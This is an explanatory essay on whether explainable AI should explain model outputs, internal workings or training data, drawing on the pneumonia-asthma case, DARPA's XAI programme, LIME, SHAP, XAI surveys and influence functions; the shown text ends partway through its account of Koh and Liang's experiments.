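# Should explainable AI explain what a model does or the data it was trained on?

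## What an explanation of an AI system can be about

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that help people understand AI systems. Many writers call it interpretability. Most of this work concerns systems that learn from examples, because even the people who build such a system often cannot tell why it gives a particular answer. The usual method is to start from an answer and look for what produced it. Some critics think this leaves out too much, since a learned system's behavior depends partly on the data it learned from. They want explanations to cover the data as well, or to start there. The most radical position would be to explain the data instead of the system.

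### From records to an output

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) uses the example of a system that assesses loan applicants. Its training data are a bank's records of past applicants, with their income, age and home address, and whether they repaid. The data-generating process is the set of events and human choices that produced those records. People applied, the bank lent to some and refused others, and someone decided which details to record. Applicants whom the bank refused have no repayment history, so the records reflect the bank's earlier lending decisions.

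Developers then choose a model, which is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In a neural network, most of the parameters are the strengths of connections between simple units. The developers also choose the data and a learning algorithm, but the algorithm normally sets the values of the parameters. It repeatedly compares the model's outputs with what really happened and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The training process consists of this algorithm, the objective (the measure of error it reduces), the order of the data and any random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters.

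After training, the bank can enter a new applicant's details, the input, and get an output. In Zednik's example the output is 0.794, which a bank employee has to know how to read as a fairly high risk. The whole chain is:

events in the world → training data → training process → parameters → output

The new applicant's details enter only at the last step, but every earlier step also helped to cause the 0.794. A request for "the reason" can therefore have several correct answers.

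### Three meanings of "why"

Somebody who asks why the system rated an applicant as risky might mean any of these:

1. **Why this output for this input?** The target of explanation, the thing the explanation is about, is the output. An answer might be that the applicant's low income raised the score. Feature attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed, give answers of this kind.
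2. **How does the model compute it?** Here the target is the model's internal workings, and an answer describes the steps between input and output.
3. **Why did the model come to behave this way?** The target is now the data and training that produced the model. An answer might be that past applicants with low incomes often failed to repay, or that the bank recorded their failures more carefully.

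Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, make a similar distinction. Their "attribute" explanations describe how a system used the features of its input. Their "model" explanations also cover how the model was derived from its training data and background knowledge. Suppose a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A map of the pixels that mattered would help its operators, but they would also want to know what in training led to the mistake, since that may suggest where else the system will make it. Sheh and Monteath call model explanations "largely forgotten" in the XAI literature, but they mostly discuss literature from the late 2010s, so the remark is a poor guide to the field in 2026.

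In 1963 the biologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about an animal's behaviour: what mechanism causes it, how it develops during the animal's life, what function it serves, and how it evolved. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 1* describes how researchers applied these questions to machines. In *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), mechanism covers what inside a machine causes its behaviour, and development covers the datasets and engineering methods through which it acquired that behaviour. Tinbergen held that an answer to one question does not replace an answer to another, and that seems right for machines too.

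What an explanation should be about also depends on who is asking. Zednik argues that an engineer who wants to change a system needs to know how it works inside, whereas a loan applicant or a regulator mostly needs to know which regularities in the world its behaviour follows. For them, transparency involves "looking out" at the environment in which the system learned or now operates. This only partly supports explaining the training data, because Zednik thinks an explanation of the system's output can sometimes meet the same need. He retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks by the weather in the photographs. A heatmap, an image that highlights the influential pixels, would have exposed the problem by highlighting the clouds, but someone would still have had to look at the photographs to learn that the friendly tanks were all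 photographed on a sunny day.

The three questions overlap somewhat. Training data attribution, which scores how much each training example contributed to an output, answers question 1 with material from question 3. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) lists this method under output explainability. A single system can also offer several kinds of explanation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model that traces its outputs to pieces of the input text, to internal concepts that people can understand, and to training data.

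### Asthma and pneumonia

The standard example of these questions having different answers comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) described that project and reanalysed one of its datasets.

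Neural networks were the most accurate models in the original study. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.) Another method in the study produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. This is medically backwards, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

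The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients. The rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, so the networks surely had too. The researchers could fix that problem, but they worried that they had no way to see what else needed fixing. For instance, if pregnant women also got aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective. They chose logistic regression instead, which had made the same mistake about asthma, but in a single visible number that a person could change.

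The 2015 reanalysis covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. Each record had 46 features. Caruana and colleagues fitted what Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, calls a glass box, a model whose design makes it easy to describe and alter. For a probability of death *p*, it has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

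The left side is the log odds of death. β₀ is a baseline, each *f*ⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each *f*ᵢⱼ covers a pair of features. Since the model only adds these terms up, anyone can plot them and see what each contributes. It was the most accurate model in the comparison, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk.

In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) fitted additive models to pneumonia records from 1989 and found that a history of asthma lowered the predicted odds of death by 20%. For a patient whose risk would otherwise be 10.9%, the predicted risk drops to about 8.9%.

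Suppose a doctor asks why this patient's score is so low. "Asthma lowered it" is a correct answer. It is also perfectly faithful, where faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the output, because the asthma term is one of the numbers in the sum. The doctor can also see the full internal computation, which is the equation above. But neither the answer nor the equation includes intensive care. Reading the dataset would not help much either, because its 46 features cover patient history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-rays, and none records treatment after admission. The missing fact is about the data-generating process, and someone who knew how hospitals treated these patients had to supply it.

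The danger becomes clearer if one splits the risk by treatment:

P(death | asthma) = P(death | asthma, intensive care) × P(intensive care | asthma) + P(death | asthma, other care) × P(other care | asthma)

A model fitted to the records estimates the left side. On the right side, the first term has most of the weight because most patients with asthma went to intensive care. A doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs to know the risk *without* that care, which is much higher but rarely shown in the records. Lengerich and colleagues likewise distinguish the "effective" risk in the data from the patient's underlying risk. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) points out that hospitals that followed such a model without interpreting it would have given asthma patients lower priority for admission, and so withdrawn the treatment that made their predicted risk low.

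Even repairing the model depends on knowing about the treatment. Without that knowledge, it would be hard to tell whether the asthma term needed repair, because a surprising pattern might be a medical discovery. Caruana and colleagues suggest setting the term to zero, or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding a missing feature closely correlated with asthma and retraining, after which asthma by itself would probably raise the predicted risk. Deleting the asthma column and retraining is risky because, as Caruana and colleagues warn, other terms change when a correlated feature is removed, so wheezing or chronic lung disease might absorb part of the effect.

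I think this case does show that output explanations are not enough, as people often say, but it is also a success for explaining models. The pattern came to light because someone could read a rule. The additive model then revealed similar patterns for chest pain and chronic lung disease, which the 1990s project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 conference talk, Caruana believes that the old neural network had also learned the chest pain pattern, unnoticed. The additive model's heart-rate curve also had an odd shape, because no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Apparently whoever prepared the data had treated those rates as normal and entered them as zero.

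### As well, first, or instead

The claim that XAI should explain data comes in three strengths, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the next.

The mildest claim is that data should be explained *as well*. Supporting it requires cases, such as the pneumonia case, where knowing about the data or training changes what people should do, and where they would not have learned this from the other explanations. Sheh and Monteath take this kind of position, since their model explanations add the training history to an account of how the system used its inputs. The claim would be weakened if people who received the extra information made no better decisions or were confused by it.

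The claim that data should be explained *first* needs to be tested by comparison. A study could give some users an explanation of the data and others an explanation of the output, then check which group is better at spotting unreliable predictions. Another could compare how many faults developers find per hour with each approach. The pneumonia case doesn't help much here, because examining the model led to the discovery about the data. A clinician could perhaps have gone through all 46 features beforehand and asked how each affected treatment, but this would be much harder with the same paper's second dataset, on hospital readmissions, which had 3,956 features.

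Explaining the data instead of the model is much harder to defend, because it requires that explanations of outputs and internal workings add nothing useful once people understand the data and training. Caruana and colleagues provide a small counterexample. They also fitted a model with smoother curves to the same pneumonia records, and it missed details that their main model picked up, such as small jumps in risk around ages 67 and 86. The same data therefore led to models that treat some patients differently. Admittedly, the choice of curves is part of the training process, but it is hard to see how anyone would have predicted those jumps from the records and the training code without fitting the model and looking at it.

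Evidence that output explanations are usually unfaithful, or that people cannot use them, would support the third claim but not establish it, since explanations of data might be just as hard to use.

### Interpretability and transparency

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as XAI. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt uses "interpretability" for questions about how a system functions or how it produced a particular output, and "transparency" for questions about how people designed, tested, deployed and governed the system. He puts documentation of training datasets under transparency. He also warns that the field has no broadly agreed definitions of these terms, so other authors may distinguish them differently.

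Under Mittelstadt's definitions, telling doctors how hospitals treated asthma patients would be a job for transparency, so someone can agree that doctors need this information and still deny that interpretability research has overlooked anything. But this division does not close the gap. Mittelstadt describes most of the methods he surveys as partial explanations, which leave out how people collected and cleaned the data and what caused the phenomena recorded in it. People also usually write documentation before anyone knows which pattern will cause trouble, so whoever documented the pneumonia records would have had to realise that the route to intensive care was worth mentioning.

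## How explainable AI came to mean explaining outputs, 2016 to 2018

Starting explanations from a single output became common between 2016 and 2018. An American military programme and a European privacy law both drew attention to individual decisions, and two new methods, LIME and SHAP, made such decisions easy to explain for almost any model.

### DARPA's end user

On 10 August 2016, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, published a call for proposals titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. It opens with some history. Early AI systems mostly drew logical inferences from symbols that people could more or less read, and they could print a trace of the steps. Researchers had worked since the 1970s on turning these traces into explanations. But the systems were expensive to build and worked badly in the real world, and machine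 learning replaced them. The new models worked better, but people could not easily read their internal representations.

People usually wrote the rules for the older systems by hand, so there was little training data to explain, and a trace of the reasoning was enough to answer most questions a user could ask. DARPA applied roughly the same idea of explanation to systems that learn from data.

DARPA's call focuses on the end user who depends on a system's decisions and "needs to understand the rationale" for them, such as an intelligence analyst who has to judge whether an algorithm's tip deserves further investigation, or a test operator who has to decide how to use an autonomous system in future missions. DARPA also ranked the abilities it hoped for by difficulty. Explaining individual decisions was the most basic, and explaining the strengths and weaknesses of the whole model came next.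 The hardest was helping users find and correct mistakes, which DARPA thought was beyond most techniques of the time.

The analyst and the operator probably didn't collect the training data and probably can't change it, so it made sense to start with the decision in front of them. Still, DARPA expected analysts to detect "model drift", where a model becomes less reliable because the world no longer resembles its training data. Knowing something about that data would surely help them detect it. The call mentions the selection of training data only in a list of design choices, along with network layers and loss functions, that developers might use to make a model's representations easier to explain.

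David Gunning, who ran the programme, and David Aha, who led its evaluation, later drew the plan as a pair of diagrams in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. In the "today" diagram, a learning process turns training data into a function that labels a picture as a cat with probability 0.93. A puzzled user has six questions, including "Why did you do that?" and "When do you fail?" In the "tomorrow" diagram, a new learning process produces an explainable model, and an interface points to the fur, whiskers and claws. Both diagrams start with training data, but none of the six questions is about the data, even though the data would often help to answer the one about failure.

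The programme began in May 2017 with 11 teams building explainable systems and one studying the psychology of explanation. At least three of the 11 did use training data:

- Carnegie Mellon University worked on systems that learn by trial and error. Its team asked which training data were most responsible for a system's choice, and improved on influence functions, a method of training data attribution.
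- Raytheon BBN built a system that answers questions about images and retrieves cases from its training data to support the answer.
- Rutgers University treated explanation as a kind of teaching. Its method looks for a small set of examples that best conveys what a model has inferred. In experiments with unfamiliar images, these examples helped people to reason more accurately about the model.

XAI researchers used training data from early on, but mostly to explain a model's decisions. In Gunning and Aha's descriptions, none of these teams told users where the data came from or how it was collected.

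DARPA took evaluation seriously. It planned to compare people who used a system with its explanations, without them, and with only some of them, and to add a control group that used an ordinary, unexplainable system. No group would get an explanation of the data instead, so the plan could not test whether explaining the data first works better.

### A right to explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect on 25 May 2018. In the years before, lawyers and computer scientists argued over whether it gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. Their debate started from the position of someone who had received a decision and wanted to know the reason.

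Similar demands arose in lending and criminal sentencing. *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (Adadi and Berrada, 2018), an early survey of XAI, mentions the "reason codes" that lenders have to give borrowers they refuse. It also discusses *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, in which a defendant challenged a court's use of risk-assessment software in his sentencing. The software's method was a trade secret, so the judge could not see how it had reached its score.

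The counterfactual explanation, which dates from this period, fits such cases well. It gives the smallest change that would have led to a different decision, for instance, "you would have got the loan if your income had been €5,000 higher". An applicant can act on this without knowing anything about machine learning. But suppose the bank had rarely lent to people in her district, so its records contain little about how they repay. The advice about income could be accurate, but she would not learn from it that the model was trained on very little data about people like her.

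### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that it works on any model, because it uses only inputs and outputs. DARPA's call cited it as an example of this approach. It relies on the idea that even a very complicated model may behave simply near a single input, much as a curve looks straight from close up.

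Suppose a model *f* gives the probability that an online post is about atheism. To explain its output for a post *x*, LIME goes through these steps:

1. **Describe the input in simple terms.** For text, this is a list *x*′ of ones, one for each word in the post. For an image, each entry would stand for a patch of similar pixels.
2. **Perturb the input.** LIME deletes words at random to make a new post *z*, and records in a list *z*′ which words remain. It does this many times, for example 5,000.
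3. **Query the model.** It runs the model on every new post and records the output *f*(*z*).
4. **Weight the new posts.** Those closer to the original count for more. The weight is π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²), where *D* measures distance and σ controls how quickly the weight falls.
5. **Fit a simple local model.** This is a weighted sum *g* of a limited number of words, chosen to make the error Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))² small.
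6. **Report the weights in *g*.** A positive weight means that the word pushed the output up, and a negative weight means that it pushed the output down.

In one of the paper's illustrations, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for this and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare the list with what she knows about flu.

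None of these steps requires the training data, so anyone who can run a model can explain its outputs, which must have helped LIME to spread. LIME also needed fairly little computing time. Explaining one output of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, took less than three seconds on a laptop when the forest had 1,000 trees. Explaining one prediction from Google's Inception image network took around ten minutes.

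Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged LIME's limits. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", a list of important patches can't explain the label, because the colour is everywhere. If the model is far from linear even close to the input, a simple sum may not describe it faithfully, but LIME can measure how well the sum fits the perturbed samples, and developers can show users the result. A sum that fits well near one post may not fit near others.

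One example in the paper shows LIME exposing a fault in the data. A classifier learned to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in a well-known collection of newsgroup messages. It was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. But when Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to one of its predictions, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. With the message headers removed, the classifier relied on the names of people who posted a lot. Testing had missed the problem because the held-back posts came from the same collection.

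Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the dataset had serious problems that were "not evident just by studying the raw data or predictions". This is only partly convincing, because the figures of 22% and 99% come from counting words in the training set, which anyone could do before training a model. Ranking the words by how well they separated the two classes would probably have put "Posting" near the top. But the list would also have contained plenty of sensible words, and it would not have shown which ones this classifier used. LIME gave people a reason to look up "Posting" in particular.

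In a second example, patient ID numbers correlated with the diagnosis in both the training and the test data. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this problem is easy to spot once an explanation lists the ID as a reason. As with asthma, though, someone would have to investigate how the records were created to learn why the ID numbers correlated with the diagnosis.

Like the pneumonia case, both examples support explaining the data as well as what the model does. They give little support to explaining the data first, and they count against explaining only the data. In the paper's user experiments, non-experts with LIME explanations could tell which of two classifiers would work better in the real world, and they greatly improved a poor newsgroup classifier by choosing which words to leave out. These users were in effect correcting for bad data, though they only saw explanations of outputs.

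### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's weights depend on choices its designers made by rule of thumb, such as how fast a perturbed example loses importance with distance. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) looked for a more principled way to divide an output among the features of an input. They used the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which divides a payoff among the players who earned it together, and treated the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff.

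Take a loan model with two features, income and age, and an applicant with a risk score of 0.8. Suppose the score is 0.2 when neither feature is known, 0.5 when only income is known, and 0.3 when only age is known. How much did each feature contribute? The answer depends on which one comes first:

| Order | Income adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then age | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
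| Age, then income | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The averages, 0.4 for income and 0.2 for age, are the Shapley values. Adding them to the starting score of 0.2 gives the output of 0.8. Income alone would add 0.3 and age alone 0.1. The remaining 0.2 of the increase appears only when both are known, and each Shapley value includes half of it.

For *M* features, let *v*(*S*) be the score when only the features in a set *S* are known. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

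φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in the set. The second bracket is what feature *i* adds to the set. The first is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, this fraction is always ½.

Lundberg and Lee's main theorem concerns explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up. It shows that only Shapley values have all of these properties:

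- **Local accuracy:** the numbers, plus the starting score, add up to the model's output.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its number does not go down.

Six existing methods, including LIME, already produced explanations of this additive form. Any of them that does not give Shapley values must therefore violate local accuracy or consistency, as LIME does with its usual settings.

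SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) applies the Shapley value to model outputs. Exact calculation becomes impractical with many features, because the number of feature sets doubles with each one added. The 46 features of the pneumonia records give about 70 trillion sets. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed Kernel SHAP, which perturbs the input and fits a linear model as LIME does, but with weights that make the result a Shapley value.

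In the loan example, the linear model has to match the scores 0.2 and 0.8 exactly, so the two contributions must add up to 0.6. Minimising (0.3 − φ₁)² + (0.1 − φ₂)² under that constraint brings the model as close as possible to the other two scores, and again gives 0.4 for income and 0.2 for age.

The theorem shows how to divide up a score once *v*(*S*) is fixed for every set. But what is the score "when only income is known"? An ordinary model needs a value for age too. SHAP's answer is to average the model's output over the ages that such an applicant might have:

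*v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*z*) | *z*ₛ]

This is the expected output given the known features *z*ₛ, so the 0.2 in the example is the average score across some population of applicants.

Calculating such averages requires data, which Shapley sampling values, an earlier method that Lundberg and Lee discuss, takes from the training set. The choice of population can matter a great deal. Suppose a linear model lowers the risk score by 0.01 for every extra $1,000 of income, and the features are independent. An applicant earns $30,000. If the average income is $50,000, her income contributes −0.01 × (30 − 50) = +0.2 to her score. If the average is $30,000, it contributes nothing, although neither the applicant nor the model has changed. Shapley values also come in two versions, which average differently when features are correlated.

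So SHAP depends on data, but people who read its output normally see only the contributions. The output doesn't show who is in the comparison population or how those people were recruited or recorded.

An even older method, Shapley regression values, handled missing features by retraining the model without them. It compared models trained with and without a feature, so its scores partly described the feature's effect on training. SHAP averages over missing features instead, which avoids retraining and made Shapley values practical for large models. As a result, SHAP explains one finished model and doesn't measure how the model would have differed if trained on other inputs.

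### Adadi and Berrada's survey

By 2018 there was enough research on XAI to need a survey. Adadi and Berrada searched preprints and six databases, including Scopus, IEEE Xplore and Google Scholar, for work published from 2004 to 2018. They combined words such as "interpretable", "explainable", "transparency" and "black box" with terms for AI or for particular kinds of algorithm, such as "deep learning" or "decision tree". They screened titles, abstracts and keywords, then followed up references and citations, and ended up with 381 papers. They mostly discussed papers that were often cited or that covered a topic well.

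These search terms favour papers about algorithms. A paper on how to document a dataset might never mention a classifier or a black box, so the search could easily have missed it. This may partly explain why the survey gives little space to data.

Adadi and Berrada found no agreed definition of XAI. They treated it as a broad effort to make AI transparent rather than a single technique, and used "interpretability" and "explainability" to mean nearly the same thing. They reported several definitions:

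- DARPA wanted explainable models that still perform well, so that people can understand and manage them.
- FICO, an American credit-scoring company, wanted to explain black boxes in a way that people could trust, without losing accuracy.
- FAT*, a research community concerned with fairness, accountability and transparency, held that people outside the field should be able to understand explanations of both the algorithms *and the data*.

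The last definition shows that one well-known idea of XAI already included explaining data in 2018.

The survey gives four reasons for wanting explanations. The first is to *justify* a decision, especially an unexpected one, and Adadi and Berrada connect this with the European right to explanation. They say that people who ask for an explanation of a decision usually want the reasons for that outcome, not a description of the system's inner workings. The second is to *control* a system by finding its flaws early. The third is to *improve* it, which is easier if one knows why it produced an output. The last is to *discover* something new. For example, AlphaGo Zero played Go much better than any human, and people would like to learn its strategies.

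Adadi and Berrada also report doubts about explainable AI from Peter Norvig, a research director at Google. He noted that humans are not very good at explaining their decisions either, and suggested judging AI systems by their outputs over time. Adadi and Berrada accept that explanations require significant resources and are not always necessary. In their view, the need depends on how opaque a system is and how much harm its mistakes can do, so targeted advertising needs less explanation than medical diagnosis.

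Their taxonomy classifies methods in three ways. A model can be simple enough to understand directly, like the additive pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, or it can need a post-hoc explanation, one that somebody computes after training. An explanation can be global, covering the whole model, or local, covering one output. And a method can be specific to one type of model or work with any. Most of the papers in the review belonged to the last group, which Adadi and Berrada divided further:

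| Group | Examples | What the explanation is about |
|---|---|---|
| Visualisation | LIME and other simple stand-in models; plots of output against input | How outputs vary with inputs |
| Knowledge extraction | Rules taken from a neural network; a small model that imitates a large one | What the network has learned |
| Influence methods | Changing an input or an internal component and measuring the effect | Which parts matter to the output |
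| Example-based explanation | Prototypes and criticisms; counterfactuals | Model behaviour, or sometimes the dataset |

"Influence" here refers to the effect of parts of an input or of a network. It is unrelated to influence functions, which are about training examples.

Training data appear most clearly in the last row. Example-based methods choose instances from a dataset instead of scoring features. A prototype is a typical instance, and a criticism is one that the prototypes represent poorly. For a set of dog photographs, the prototypes might be Labradors on lawns, and the criticisms might be a hairless dog and a dog in a Halloween costume. The survey describes an algorithm called MMD-critic that finds both automatically. It comes closer than any other method in the taxonomy to explaining the data themselves, because it also works on unlabelled data, where it describes the dataset as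 a whole without a predictive model.

Counterfactuals are in the same group, but they describe hypothetical inputs and need not describe the training data. The taxonomy has no category for the events that produced the training records, how people selected, labelled or cleaned them, or the order in which a model was trained on them. Adadi and Berrada use the pneumonia study to show that medicine needs explainable models. They describe the asthma pattern as inferred by the neural network, though its cause was how hospitals treated these patients.

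Adadi and Berrada also noted that few researchers tried to measure the quality of explanations. Later papers often repeat their figure that only 5% of the 381 papers, or about 19, dealt with evaluation. In one experiment they describe, which compared transparent models with black boxes, people were better at predicting the output of a transparent model with few inputs, but their trust in the model and the size of their own prediction errors did not differ significantly. If evaluation was that rare, the popularity of output explanations in 2018 is weak evidence that they helped people.

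Adadi and Berrada share the field's focus on model behaviour. When they discuss the role of people in XAI, the thing to be explained is the original model. They criticise the field for vague terminology, for taking too little from the social sciences, and for a lack of evaluation. These criticisms concern how researchers explain models, and researchers could address all of them without explaining the training data. The closing discussion has headings on formalism, teamwork between humans and machines, combining methods, other kinds of intelligent system, and economics, but none on training data.

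There are two small exceptions. The survey quotes the FAT* definition, and it lists data science among the four fields that XAI needs, because data affect both accuracy and explainability. Neither changes the taxonomy. Later papers can therefore reasonably cite the survey for a definition of XAI as the explanation of models, but not as an early protest against the neglect of data.

### How later surveys drew the field

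The widely cited 2019 survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues puts more weight on the audience, defining explainable AI as AI that gives a particular audience details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand. Explanations can therefore differ from one audience to another, but each is still meant to help people understand how the system functions.

The same survey includes a passage on critical data studies, a field that examines how people produce and use data and what assumptions they build into them. The missing fact about intensive care would fit naturally under this topic. However, the passage is in a discussion of challenges and future research, while the survey's taxonomy of methods mainly covers models that are transparent by design and post-hoc explanations of models that are not. By 2019, then, a mainstream survey included questions about where data come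 from, but as a topic for future work.

The older view has lasted. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 survey by Mersha, Lam and colleagues, still introduces XAI as a way of explaining how models make decisions and predictions.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, made a bigger change. They call their view "data-centric" and sort research by purpose:

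1. **Interpretations** explain how a model reached an output. LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals are here.
2. **Influences** concern the training data. Some of these methods do training data attribution, and others look for examples that are hard to learn or carry the wrong label.
3. **Insights** are new knowledge about a subject, such as medicine, that people gain from models and data.

In Adadi and Berrada's taxonomy, training data mainly appeared in part of one group of techniques. Xiong and colleagues make explaining training data one of three main purposes of XAI, partly because there was much more research to report. For instance, Data Shapley had by then applied the Shapley formula to training examples instead of features. Xiong and colleagues also give a practical reason for this category: finding the examples that most affect a model can help developers improve its training.

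Later researchers are less confident about feature attribution than earlier ones were. When they applied several attribution methods to the same inputs, the methods highlighted different parts, so they recommend testing whether each explanation is faithful to the model.

"Data-centric" is a slightly misleading name for this survey. Xiong and colleagues treat XAI as a form of data mining, in which analysts collect, prepare and analyse data and then report the results. By "data" they mean anything an analyst can use for this, including test samples, training logs, saved copies of a half-trained model and heatmaps. LIME counts as data-centric in this sense because it creates perturbed samples and fits a model to them, even though it never looks at the training set. The survey therefore supports studying training data too, but its label is not evidence that XAI should explain them first. The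 influence methods are also mostly tools for developers. A list of mislabelled images is useful to someone who can correct the labels and retrain the model, but a loan applicant or a patient would need to know whose records the system learned from and what those records leave out.

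## Tracing an output back to training examples

LIME and SHAP estimate which parts of an input mattered to a trained model. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) wanted to explain how the model came from its training data, so they asked what it would have predicted if one particular training example had been missing. Answering this by retraining without each example in turn would take 50,000 extra training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. Koh and Liang therefore adapted the influence function, which statisticians had developed mostly for small datasets and simple models.

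### The influence function

Let *L*(*z*, θ) be the loss, or error, of a model with parameters θ on an example *z*. The goal of training on *n* examples is to find the parameters θ̂ that minimize the average loss *R*(θ) = (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*z*ᵢ, θ). The derivation assumes that *R* is smooth and strictly convex, or roughly, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The symbol ∇ is the gradient, or slope, with respect to the parameters.

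1. At the lowest point the slope is zero, so ∇*R*(θ̂) = 0.
2. Give one example *z* a little extra weight ε. The lowest point moves to θ̂ + Δ, where ∇*R*(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.
3. For a small move, each slope is roughly its old value plus its rate of change times Δ. Let *H* be the Hessian of *R*, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the bowl curves in each direction. Then ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂) + [*H* + ε∇²*L*(*z*, θ̂)] Δ ≈ 0.
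4. Solving for the move gives Δ ≈ −[*H* + ε∇²*L*(*z*, θ̂)]⁻¹ ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).
5. When ε is tiny, the ε inside the bracket hardly matters. Dropping it leaves Δ ≈ −ε *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).

So the influence of *z* on the parameters is −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ̂) for each unit of extra weight. Since every example starts with a weight of 1/*n*, deleting one means setting ε to −1/*n*. To get the effect on a particular prediction, multiply by the slope of the loss on that test example:

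influence on test loss = −∇*L*(*z*_test, θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂)

The gradient of *z* gives the direction and strength of its pull on the parameters. The inverse Hessian accounts for how tightly the other examples constrain the parameters in each direction. Where that constraint is loose, even a weak pull can change the parameters a lot.

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, which should lie close to the four measurements 1, 2, 3 and 10. With the loss ½(*z* − θ)², training gives their mean, 4. The gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and the curvature *H* is 1, so the influence of the 10 is 6. Deleting the 10 corresponds to ε = −¼, so the estimated change in θ is −¼ × 6 = −1.5, from 4 to 2.5. Retraining without the 10 would instead give 2, the mean of the other three measurements.

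The gap comes from step 5, which leaves out the change in curvature that step 4 includes. Each measurement contributes a quarter of the bowl's curvature, so deleting the 10 leaves a shallower bowl with a curvature of ¾. The same pull then moves the lowest point further, by 1.5 ÷ ¾ = 2. For a mean of *n* numbers, the influence estimate is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true change, so it is 25% too small here but only about 0.002% too small with 55,000 examples.

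The error returns when many examples are deleted at once. Deleting both the 3 and the 10 lowers the mean from 4 to 1.5, but their two influence estimates add up to a drop of only 1.25, half the true drop. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) addressed this in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* with a more detailed approximation for groups, whose estimates correlated better with the true effects in linear models.

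### Koh and Liang's experiments

A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is too large to invert directly. For each prediction, Koh and Liang instead solved once for the product of *H*⁻¹ and the test gradient, then multiplied the result by the gradient of each training example.

They checked the estimates against retraining. For logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the retraining results. They also tried a small neural network that broke the assumptions, since its loss was not bowl-shaped and training had not converged. After they added a constant to the Hessian (damping), the correlation was still 0.86. This was encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 parameters and the comparison covered only the 100 examples with the largest estimated influence. The retraining also continued from the existing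 parameters instead of starting over.

In another experiment, two image classifiers both correctly recognised a picture of a clownfish. One was a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, and the other was Google's Inception network with only its last layer retrained. For the support vector machine, the influential images were those with similar pixels, and images of dogs mostly pushed it towards the wrong answer. For Inception, the influential images shared the distinctive look of clownfish, and some of the most helpful ones were of dogs. Both models had the same 1,800 training images for this task, so nobody could have worked out from those images alone which ones mattered to which model. (Inception had also seen many other images beforehand.)

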